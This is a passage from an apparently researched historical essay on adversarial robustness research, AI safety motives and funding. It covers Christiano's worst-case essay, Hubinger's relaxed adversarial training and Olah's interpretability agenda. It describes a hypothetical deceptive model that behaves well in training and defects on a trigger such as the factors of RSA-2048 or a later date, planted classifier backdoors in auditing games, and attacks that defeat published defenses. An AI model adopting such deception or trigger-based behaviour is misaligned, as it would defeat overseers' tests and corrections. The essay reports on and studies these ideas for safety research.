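Adversarial training remained the standard defense, and larger networks and more data improved it. By 2025 the best CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a fixed set of strong attacks, classified about three quarters of the images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8 units out of 255, the limit Mądry and colleagues had used. Their own network had managed 45.8% against a weaker attack. Despite this progress, the best entries still misclassified about one image in four under attack, on a dataset of tiny pictures with only ten classes. Theoretical work continued in 2026 with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

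In 2024 the researcher Stanislav Fort tried to make image classifiers robust without adversarial training. Fort's method, inspired by biological vision, shows a network several versions of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Fort reported robustness equal to or better than the best known, using a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual computation. Changes that fooled the network also tended to look like the target class to people. Within months, Carlini and several coauthors designed an adaptive attack that removed most of the reported robustness. They found that the method's randomness and its combining of predictions had obscured the gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described the same kind of failure six years earlier.

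Tests of adversarially trained networks gave more encouraging results. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained ImageNet classifiers to resist small changes to images, then attacked them with larger changes, up to an ℓ2 distance of 30 (two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart). The altered images changed the judgments of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. To fool these networks, the attack had to change how the picture looked to people too.

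The essay suggests from this that better training, perhaps with much more computation, could eventually remove the difference between what classifiers and people see. A commenter thought adversarial training only treats the symptoms. It requires a list of permitted changes and a correct label for every altered image. The original label works for small changes to a photograph, but the commenter saw no equivalent for an AI system that searches freely for situations its evaluator will rate highly.

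## Worst-case behaviour as a safety problem

Adversarial training protects a classifier against the input changes its designers anticipated, so its practical value depends on whether real attackers keep to those changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that they rarely do. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make changes too small for anyone to notice and found none, though they easily found attackers without that restriction.

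| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, malware |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | A banned visitor disguised to pass both cameras and guards |
| An altered version of a given item, with its content intact | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| A given item with an unnoticeable change | None found |

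Perhaps the most common example in papers on defenses was a stop sign altered slightly to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Neither requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so a self-driving car has to handle a missing sign no matter how robust its classifier is.

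The usual norm limits also exclude some changes that people would hardly notice, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel.

A defense can make simple attacks easier. Gilmer and colleagues described a "test set attack," in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD was less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network, so this attacker would need about eight tries instead of 21. Nobody had broken their MNIST defense within its limit on how much each pixel could change, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues changed background pixels without that limit and left the digit readable.

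Goodfellow, one of the five authors, set out a different view in the same paper. Goodfellow thought the number of possible errors mattered less for security than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces a vanishing fraction of all possible images, but it reliably fools an undefended network. Designers should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present. If a share *q* of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error is

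(1 − q) × (error on ordinary inputs) + q × (error under attack)

For one defense, adversarial logit pairing, the lower error under attack outweighed the higher error on ordinary inputs only if *q* was at least 7.1%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally meant small pixel changes as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and hoped that solving it would help with other problems. By 2018 the best defenses trained models directly against pixel changes within the allowed limit, and did not seem to help against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers either to study realistic attackers or to present their work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

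In 2019 Catherine Olsson, who had worked on robustness at Google Brain, distinguished adversarial examples as an unsolved research problem from adversarial examples as a real-world threat. Olsson wrote that machine-learning experts usually understood the difference but that journalists and policy people often missed it. The idea drew on Abram Demski's distinction between work on an intellectual puzzle and work that serves a practical strategy. Demski studies agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, and Olsson noticed that researchers in that field and in robustness had similar trouble explaining why their work mattered. One reader wondered how many robustness researchers shared Olsson's view, since many papers presented new kinds of adversarial example without giving either reason for studying them.

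Nicholas Carlini makes a similar case in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Labelling a picture of a cat "guacamole" is harmless, but Carlini takes it as evidence of how easily someone can make a model perform badly in settings that matter. This argument includes the concession that small pixel changes are a poor model of real attacks, so it is convincing only if research on them also helps with other failures.

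### Corrupted, unfamiliar and unforeseen images

Some researchers studied failures that need no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested classifiers on snow, blur, low contrast and other common faults in photographs. For corruptions *c* drawn from a set *C*, they measured average accuracy,

E_c [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ],

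instead of accuracy under the worst permitted change.

ImageNet-C tests classifiers on images altered by 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, misclassified 43.5% of clean images, while the later ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. Error on corrupted images fell much less, with ResNet-50's averaging 76.7% of AlexNet's.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and three colleagues, introduced a set of unaltered photographs that fool classifiers. A newly trained ResNet-50 labeled only 2.17% of them correctly. This low score is partly because the researchers chose photographs that other ResNet-50 networks had misclassified, but other kinds of model also did poorly on them. A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests whether a model assigns low confidence to unfamiliar images.

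Classifiers later became much better at the difficult photographs. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), 801 of 962 models scored below 30% on them, but accuracy rose quickly among models that classified more than 80% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. Attacks may be a more persistent problem. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were highly vulnerable, although safety researchers had often assumed that systems would become adversarially robust as they became more capable.

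Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well training against pixel changes protects networks from other attacks. They chose six attacks that the networks had not been trained on, including warping and artificial fog and snow optimized to cause errors. A score of 100 meant that a network did as well against an attack as one trained on that attack. A network trained on changes of up to 16 units per pixel scored 89.1 against such changes but averaged 37.5 on the six other attacks.

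An ordinary network averaged 14.0 on the other attacks, so some of the protection did carry over. But more of the same training could weaken that protection. Raising the training limit from 8 to 16 units improved the score on pixel changes from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the other attacks from 42.2 to 37.5, a drop that tests using only pixel changes would have missed.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

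Testing against six unforeseen attacks still covers only a fixed list. In September 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, including Olsson, Goodfellow and Paul Christiano, from Google Brain and OpenAI) proposed a contest that would allow any attack. The goal was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, whether an attacker or an accident produces the input. For example, a home assistant that is unsure whom its owner wants to message can ask, but one that is confidently wrong may send private text to a stranger.

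In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) proposed a contest based on telling birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably, and ordinary networks can correctly classify every picture in a standard test set, but a program written without machine learning probably could not do it. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive its code and weights, and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Brown and Olsson suggested that attackers take new photographs, edit existing ones or use 3D rendering software. A single clear picture of a bird that the model confidently called a bicycle would defeat the defense.

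Because there was no limit on how a photograph could be changed, researchers could not rely on its original label, so people had to judge every submission. At least three judges would look at each picture, which counted only if all of them were certain that it showed either a bird or a bicycle, and not both. The instructions also asked them to be confident that no other judge would disagree. The bird or bicycle had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture.

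Half of the prize money would go to the first defense to survive 90 days, and the other half to successful attackers. The organizers had not yet decided the amount. They planned to publish new attacks every week, and any new defense had to withstand all earlier attacks.

A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so the organizers also required defenses to answer on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. The detailed rules required all of those answers to be right, although the main text of the proposal asked only for 80% accuracy. Someone in an online discussion asked whether the best strategy for defenders would still be to abstain on everything outside the private set. Another participant replied that defenders could not see that set. They might learn about it by submitting many models, but the organizers could run extra tests on a suspicious entry. The same participant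 thought a model that noticed tampering and abstained would deserve to win.

Abstaining on strange pictures would not have been enough, because attackers could run the model on their own computers and try ordinary new photographs until one fooled it, as in the test set attack. If the model confidently mislabeled one clear photograph in 100,000, an attacker would need to try about 100,000 to find one. The contest therefore required far more than high accuracy, even on unaltered pictures.

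The organizers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. The first searched through rotations and shifts of each picture. The second, SPSA, changed pixels using a gradient estimated from the model's outputs. The third, the boundary attack, used only the model's decisions and moved along the border between the two labels. The table shows accuracy when a model answered on 80% of the pictures.

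| Defense | Clean | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained for the task | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR adversarial training (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are the organizers' baselines, and outside teams submitted the other two defenses. On the warm-up's other dataset, a small network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method scored 0% against rotations and shifts. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that defenses against pixel changes did not generalize.

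The organizers had warned that a perfect score in the warm-up would prove little. They wrote a defense of a few lines that stopped both pixel attacks without making the underlying model any harder to fool. It added slight random noise to the input and rounded the output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the decision boundary that the boundary attack tried to follow, and the rounding hid the small differences in output that SPSA needed to estimate a gradient.

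The organizers planned to offer prizes once someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up. After the perfect entry of December 2019, they announced that they were verifying it and preparing the main contest, but they seem never to have held that contest. Their public notice still describes the warm-up as under way, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing of the contest's code, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020. The contest left no evidence on whether a classifier could survive 90 days of unrestricted attack.

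### Malign and benign failures

In a February 2018 essay, Christiano had explained why worst-case performance mattered for systems far more powerful than image classifiers. If such a system fails catastrophically, it may quickly cause irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training data is not enough. He thought the difficulty of improving worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons people might be unable to align AI built with roughly the methods then in use.

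The essay accepted that a system might make errors. Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign failures, in which it continues to act competently but for a goal nobody intended. A benign failure can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can. Malign failures are worse because they systematically work against human values. Christiano thought they were also less likely, and that researchers might be able to rule them out even in the worst case.

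The line between the two is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system may put all its ability into pursuing something the person does not want. Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for corrigible systems, which accept and assist correction, instead of optimal ones, but he called this hope highly speculative.

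By this definition, an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon has failed benignly, because it has no goal to pursue. Adversarial examples are therefore weak evidence about malign failures. Christiano used research on classifiers mainly as a source of methods.

### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

Christiano assumed that an overseer could recognize a catastrophic output when shown it with the input. Amplification, such as having a person work with many copies of an AI system, would make the overseer smarter than the model. The goal was a model that never gives an output the overseer would consider catastrophic. In the essay, he proposed adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to reach this goal, and cited six papers as examples. Five study image classifiers, and the sixth presents Reluplex, a program for proving properties of neural networks.

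In Christiano's version of adversarial training, the adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, but it may miss some however long it searches. Christiano imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 20th would take 12 days and the 30th would take 34 years. The world is much more complex than any training procedure and would still produce failures that the adversary had missed.

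Christiano suggested making the search easier by giving the adversary interpretability tools, or by letting it alter some of the model's internal activations as well as its input. An adversary with complete control of the activations could make any model fail, so researchers would have to limit that control without excluding failures that could arise naturally.

Verification tries to prove that no input causes bad behavior. Christiano thought this might be feasible for a large network if designers trained it to be easy to verify and proved only a simple property. Stating the property looked like the more serious obstacle. For an image classifier, the property can be that no change to the image within a certain limit alters the label, but nobody knows how to define "catastrophe" so precisely. One suggestion was to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition and verify a faster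 model against it.

Another suggestion was to avoid a formal definition by giving the adversary extra powers and showing that it still cannot cause a catastrophe. The certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues uses a similar relaxation for images, since it also covers combinations of hidden-unit activations that no real image produces. The certificate still relies on a correct label, so it solves only part of the problem.

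Transparency means examining a model's internal computation for signs of how it might fail. Christiano illustrated this with a thought experiment in which aliens breed simulated humans to solve mathematical problems. From behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that the humans will always cooperate. If they could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape.

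Christiano argued that researchers had a good chance of detecting malign failures with interpretability techniques. Such a failure requires intelligent behavior, and gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. Researchers could therefore look for that part while the model processes its training data. The essay's examples were *Feature Visualization* and the work of Simonyan and colleagues on image gradients. Both are still very far from showing why an agent cooperates.

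The essay also warned against repeatedly training a model on failures that transparency tools reveal, because this might remove only the failures that people can understand. Christiano thought researchers should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great confidence in their tools.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah doubted that these techniques could provide a guarantee. An adversary would have to find every way a system could fail, and even if it did, nobody would have a strong argument that it had. Christiano's replies did not address this point, which is serious because new attacks had often defeated published defenses for image classifiers.

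Shah objected that most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the definition of good behavior, whereas consulting an overseer is slow. Christiano expected the overseer to need only somewhat more resources to run than the model, so verification would also need only somewhat more. Shah then suggested that a guarantee might require orders of magnitude more queries than training does, especially in a complex environment. Christiano answered that it would not necessarily require so many if the property is easy to satisfy and the useful behavior is hard to learn. Shah agreed that the resources needed for verification were not a clear obstruction.

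Shah had also thought that the argument about transparency depended on models generalizing poorly beyond their training data. Christiano explained that a model might well act intelligently in new situations, but only by using parts that had done something in training, and Shah accepted this. Christiano's explanation does not answer Shah's other objection to transparency, that people may not understand everything the tools show them. Shah still wanted more research on all three techniques because each could prevent some failures.

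### Describing an input without producing it

Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, based on research done at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor, addresses failures that no adversary could trigger during training. It concerns a model that performs well in training but later behaves "unacceptably" on some input. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Christiano's standard for acceptable behaviour had to be strict enough that people could be happy with any model that always met it and also earned high reward on average, but lenient enough not to make a hard task much harder.

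Hubinger used a simple model to show how little good behavior in training may prove. Suppose training lasts *m* steps and deployment lasts *n*, and the model has the same unknown chance of behaving acceptably at every step. If every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, then after *m* acceptable steps the probability of at least one unacceptable step in deployment is

n / (m + n + 1)

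If training and deployment each last a million steps, the probability is about one half. It falls to about 0.1% if deployment lasts only 1,000 steps, but few people would train a system for a million steps and then use it for so few.

The calculation also assumes that deployment is like training. A deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that training will not change its goals, would look for differences between the two. In Christiano's example, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number. Nobody had published the factors, but someone probably would one day. The model would pass every test, because an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. A model could also distinguish deployment from training more simply, by checking the date.

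Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input that would make the model fail, without having to produce it. Such a description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The description cannot include the failure itself, as in "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the model would then have no way to avoid failing.

Hubinger preferred to allow any description and weight it by how likely it was to come true. The probability of unacceptable behavior under a description α is then approximately

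P(α holds in deployment) × P(unacceptable behavior | α holds)

If a description has a 1% chance of coming true and the model would then have a 50% chance of misbehaving, the chance of both is 0.5%. Far-fetched descriptions contribute very little, so nobody has to list forbidden ones.

An amplified version of the model would estimate both probabilities. It would need to know roughly what deployment will be like and how the model would react to prime factors that nobody has found. It cannot learn the latter by running the model on the input, so Hubinger expected the result to depend heavily on transparency tools and on whether the model could deceive them. The overseer also consists partly of the model it oversees, so if the model is already deceptive, the overseer may be too. Hubinger suggested keeping humans involved, at least at first, and using an older version of the model that people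 still trusted.

Researchers who suspect that an image will fool a classifier can check by running the classifier on it. Relaxed adversarial training does without this check and relies on interpretability to predict what a model would do. Image research gives little reason to trust such predictions. In a 2021 test by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, feature visualizations only slightly improved people's guesses about a single channel.

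## Who did this work, why, and who paid

Between 2015 and 2020, some researchers worked on image classifiers because they feared superintelligent AI, while others only wanted to know why neural networks fail. They often worked together, and their papers on adversarial examples read much the same. Their statements, employers and funders give a better idea of their reasons, though the evidence is much fuller for some researchers than for others.

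### Safety researchers, security researchers and people in between

Christiano, Steinhardt and Olah had declared an interest in long-term safety by 2016, when they wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with three others. Christiano was the most explicit. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, lists the directions he proposed for "AI control": reliability and robustness, reward learning, and deliberation and amplification. He drew on image research for his essay on worst-case performance and helped write the proposal for the bird-or-bicycle contest, but vision was never his main subject. Steinhardt worked on certified defenses at Stanford and also advised Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made AI risk one of its priorities.

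Carlini, Goodfellow and Mądry gave other reasons. Carlini came from computer security and studied harmless errors because they reveal how easily someone could cause harmful ones. Goodfellow presented small pixel changes as a toy problem for machine learning, and later asked how often real attackers would appear. Mądry, who had worked on the theory of algorithms, treated robustness as an optimization problem. They may also have been privately concerned about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later funded Mądry's research "as a means to improve AI safety", but that was the funder's purpose and may not have been Mądry's.

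After working on robustness at Google Brain and organizing the contest with Brown, Olsson joined Open Philanthropy and investigated many of its grants to robustness researchers, including the one to Mądry.

Brown's motives are harder to determine. The contest called for a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, which people might want for a home assistant as much as for a superintelligence. Brown helped found Anthropic, an AI company with a stated safety mission, in 2021, but that is weak evidence of Brown's motives in 2018. The same caution applies to Hendrycks, who co-founded the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in 2022. The 2019 image benchmarks measured ordinary reliability, although Hendrycks built them with Steinhardt and with Thomas Dietterich, who already had a safety grant.

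### Auditing, design and feedback

Chris Olah led the Clarity team at OpenAI, which did the circuits research, and his motives are the best documented. Hubinger (2019) described them in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with him, and warned that the description was an interpretation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Olah commented on the post that it was pretty accurate. It lists four ways he expected interpretability to help, in his order of importance.

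The first use of interpretability tools was auditing, in which developers would check what a system had learned before releasing it. If they found that it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. For this use, Olah assumed that the system was not trying to deceive the tools.

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described what he would settle for if researchers could not fully understand a model. They might still understand one part of it well enough to tell whether it was manipulating someone. Failing that, they might catch some problems without being able to promise that they would catch them all. The number they caught would give people an idea of how common such problems were becoming.

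The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a classifier, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. As an invented example, suppose the alteration raises the score for "rifle" by

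20 × max(0, dog + cat − 1),

where *dog* and *cat* are 1 if the network detects that animal and 0 if it does not. A dog alone adds nothing, and neither does a cat, so tests on pictures of single animals would reveal nothing wrong. An auditor who traced the connections into the "rifle" score would find a neuron that takes its input from dog and cat detectors, and would have good reason to be suspicious.

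Olah hoped that auditors who could find faults planted by an opponent would also find faults that nobody had planted. The game is easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor knows there is a fault to find. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, wanted to know how the auditors had done. Ben Pace, another commenter, was unsure that a readable system would be secure, since programmers find it very hard to secure existing software that was not designed to be secure.

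Olah also wanted designers to improve models by understanding them instead of by trial and error. He compared machine learning to bridge building. People who have only watched builders pile up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing.

In the comments, Olah gave an example from InceptionV1, where the neurons that detect curved three-dimensional surfaces all form in one place. Adding neurons there could help the network handle such surfaces better. But Olah admitted that while his team was working this out, someone else had added a lot of layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

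If such design worked, it would probably speed up the development of powerful AI, which Hubinger reported that Olah saw as a real drawback. Olah was willing to bet that the benefits were larger. If understanding worked better than trial and error, the field would get a safer way of working along with faster progress. Otherwise, there would be little acceleration to worry about. One commenter thought that some understanding might be more dangerous than none, because it might be enough to build capable systems but not to control them. Olah's example of the added layers suggests that interpretability in 2019 was still too weak for either outcome.

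His third reason, feedback on process, comes from "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", which proposed training models on people's judgments of the models' internal reasons, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The team was also developing "model diffing", a way to compare two models by the concepts they use. Hubinger thought an overseer could use it to track how a model changed during relaxed adversarial training.

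### Microscope AI

The fourth reason was an alternative to building agents. Developers would train a model to predict data, then inspect it to see what it had learned about the world. People or an automated process would use that knowledge to decide what to do, and the model itself would take no actions. Olah liked to explain the idea with Google Translate. People use it for its translations, whereas a "microscope AI" would give them access to everything the program had learned about languages in training.

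According to Hubinger, Olah liked to point out that the safety community seemed to have accepted that it had to build agents, despite their dangers and its own talk of avoiding races to the bottom. Hubinger added that Eric Drexler, who had proposed developing AI as a collection of separate services, was a notable exception. Olah mostly agreed with the usual argument for building agents, that they will outcompete systems that do not act. He thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on his other three reasons.

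A commenter asked Olah whether he was assuming that reinforcement learning agents are more dangerous than models trained in other ways. Olah said yes, because agents raise a much wider range of concerns about accidents.

Others debated whether a microscope AI would be safe. One participant argued that it would be useful even if its goals were wrong, since people would only read it and would tell it almost nothing about themselves. Another replied that developers still have to train the model, and that training rewards useful answers as it does in any other system. Steven Byrnes thought the important property was that the model should not work out the consequences of its own outputs, because a system that never does so cannot set out to manipulate anyone. He considered it an open question whether any training procedure could safely produce such a model.

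Filan suggested Go as a test of whether people can learn new things by looking inside a program. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years and had changed how people played, but players had learned from the programs' moves and estimated winning chances. As far as Filan knew, nobody had discovered anything new about Go by looking inside one. Few people may have tried, so this is not strong evidence against the idea, but Go is a setting where looking inside a program should have been useful.

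### Olah's comments on his own motives

Olah also wrote in the comments that these ideas were not his alone, and credited a community of researchers around *Distill*, the online journal that published much of the work on feature visualization and circuits. Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI", and the idea owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. Not everyone in this community agreed with Olah about safety, so his reasons cannot be taken as those of the whole circuits team.

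Olah added that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks for almost seven years, and found even the partial answers beautiful. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that he was not very confident about what the safety problem was. He had learned from experience that people easily go wrong when they theorize about it in advance, so he preferred to study real systems and find out how they might be unsafe.

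Olah's safety motive was still genuine. He had co-written "Concrete Problems" three years before Hubinger's post, and he could explain in detail how his research might prevent harm. But he might well have studied the insides of neural networks even if he had never worried about advanced AI.

### Distill and the machine-learning career

Interpretability was a risky specialty for a young researcher. Universities and companies mostly hired and promoted people for conference papers that set new benchmark records, which a careful description of an existing network did not do. Olah helped found *Distill* in 2017 to give such work academic standing. The journal published visualizations of machine-learning systems and articles that only explained known results more clearly. It supported interactive diagrams and was designed to meet the formal requirements of an academic journal so that other researchers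 would cite its articles.

Olah argued for switching to interpretability because many easy discoveries remained and the work needed less computing power than training the largest models, so researchers outside the big laboratories could still contribute. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study connections and pathways and would find experiments on neural networks much easier to run than experiments on animals.

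He had less to offer researchers who cared mainly about performance. In 2018 he asked several respected machine-learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. In the later review, Filan still thought the field offered too little reward for the effort.

### Reasons for choosing images

Olah defended his work on vision mainly by pointing to his progress. In his first three years or so, he tried several approaches that failed, such as visualizing very small networks. After DeepDream, he needed about two more years to see how to use it as a scientific tool. By 2019, people often told him that his methods would fail on models that plan, use language, learn by reinforcement or are much larger. He considered this a reasonable concern, but recalled that in 2013 many people had also thought it impossible to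 really understand vision models.

Hubinger reported that Olah believed weak networks rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for clear ones, and that this made InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah expected models to become clearer until they reached roughly human performance, and then to develop concepts that people would find increasingly alien. Later tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel on nine vision models count against the prediction that models become clearer as they approach human performance.

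Images were useful in robustness research because people can see when a model is wrong about them, which was one reason Brown and Olsson chose birds and bicycles. Fuxin Li's project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong* cites adversarial images as evidence that trained networks are often not robust.

### The 2015 grants

Li's project was part of the first formal grant competition for AI safety research. Elon Musk had promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 when it found more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. The total was $6.5 million for 37 researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

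Three of these grants are especially close to the research on classifiers:

- Li received $121,642 to study when deep networks fail. As Future of Life Institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017) describes, Li's team began by estimating how confident a convolutional network should be in its predictions.
- Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160, according to Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*.
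- Dietterich, at Oregon State University, received $200,000 for work on detecting and explaining anomalies, as Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports.

Together they come to about $577,000, or 9% of the total. Several other projects were about agents. One team proposed toy models of agents that would not resist correction, and another wanted to build programs that reason about modifying themselves. Christiano led one of several projects on how AI systems might learn what people value.

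Open Philanthropy considered transparency and robustness to changes in context particularly promising, though with low confidence. It also thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the grant winners. The organizers had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected this was one reason some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants.

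Receiving a safety grant does not prove that a researcher was motivated by safety. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the program after a year and a half, it had become more concerned that some proposals mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the program and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Those totals cover every subject in the program, including economics and law, so they do not show how much work the grants produced on image classifiers.

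### Open Philanthropy's later grants

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, soon began to support some of the same people directly. Its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a grant of $1,337,600 over four years, awarded in May 2017. A year later it committed about $1,245,000 to seven doctoral students, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. One of them was Raghunathan, whom Liang supervised. The certified defenses that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published in 2018 thus came from a group that two safety funders had already backed. Steinhardt then moved to Berkeley, and Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a December 2019 grant of $1,111,000 for his students there. The grant covered robustness, value learning and other topics.

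Some of the sums were small. Open Philanthropy paid $2,351 for computing and other technology expenses for the study of unforeseen attacks by Kang and colleagues. It also gave $100,000 to Dan Boneh and the doctoral student Florian Tramèr at Stanford for research on machine-learning security. Security researchers probe the worst-case performance of models, which Open Philanthropy considered a promising way to ensure that a model also does the right thing in new situations. It did not require the researchers it funded to share its concern about advanced AI.

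Most of the grants specifically for adversarial robustness came after 2020. Open Philanthropy dates its first support for Cihang Xie's group to January 2021, and Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's to August 2021. (Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants.) The other grants in the table probably belong to the same series, because Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Dimitris Tsipras)* has the same three-year term and stated purpose as the rest, and Olsson investigated at least seven of the nine.

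| Recipient | Amount | Earlier work | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Adversarial training | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt, University of Washington | $730,000 | Adversarial training, with Mądry | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | $590,000 | Tests of feature visualization with people | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Adversarial training, with Mądry | Open Philanthropy |
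| Dawn Song, Berkeley | $330,000 | *Natural Adversarial Examples*, with Hendrycks | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Certified defenses | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | Adversarial tests of language systems | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | The RobustBench leaderboard | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, Santa Cruz | $265,000 | The random resizing defense | Open Philanthropy |

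The nine grants total about $4.6 million. They went to people who were already well known in the field, and if they all date from 2021, they cannot be why anyone chose to study image classifiers before then.

Government money for machine-learning security was available earlier and in larger amounts. Photonics Media (2018) reported that the US National Science Foundation had granted $10 million, more than twice the total of the nine grants, to a new Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning to understand and reduce security risks. Boneh, Liang and Song were members, according to UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, so the same researchers could receive money from a funder concerned about security and another concerned about advanced AI.

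The circuits work depended more on Olah's salary than on grants of this kind. He spent four years at Google Brain, then led the interpretability team at OpenAI until he left in December 2020 and later helped start Anthropic.

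## Did the utility-maximizer framing alone direct the field's attention?

Some critics of early AI safety research argue that researchers chose their problems by picturing advanced AI as a utility maximizer. They could mean that this framing was the only influence on what researchers studied, the main one, or one of several. A single well-documented exception refutes the first version. Testing the second would require a careful count of how much of the field's work had other causes. The third is hard to deny. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, put the kind of argument Omohundro had made about a chess robot into mathematics. Nobody would have written it without thinking of AI as something that pursues goals.

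### Who holds which version

In a 2020 talk, Tan Zhi-Xuan, a doctoral student at MIT, listed five philosophical tendencies in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in people's interests. Two of them closely match the utility-maximizer framing. Researchers treated rationality as maximizing expected value, and they thought about ethics in terms of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan traced both tendencies to economics, computer science and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

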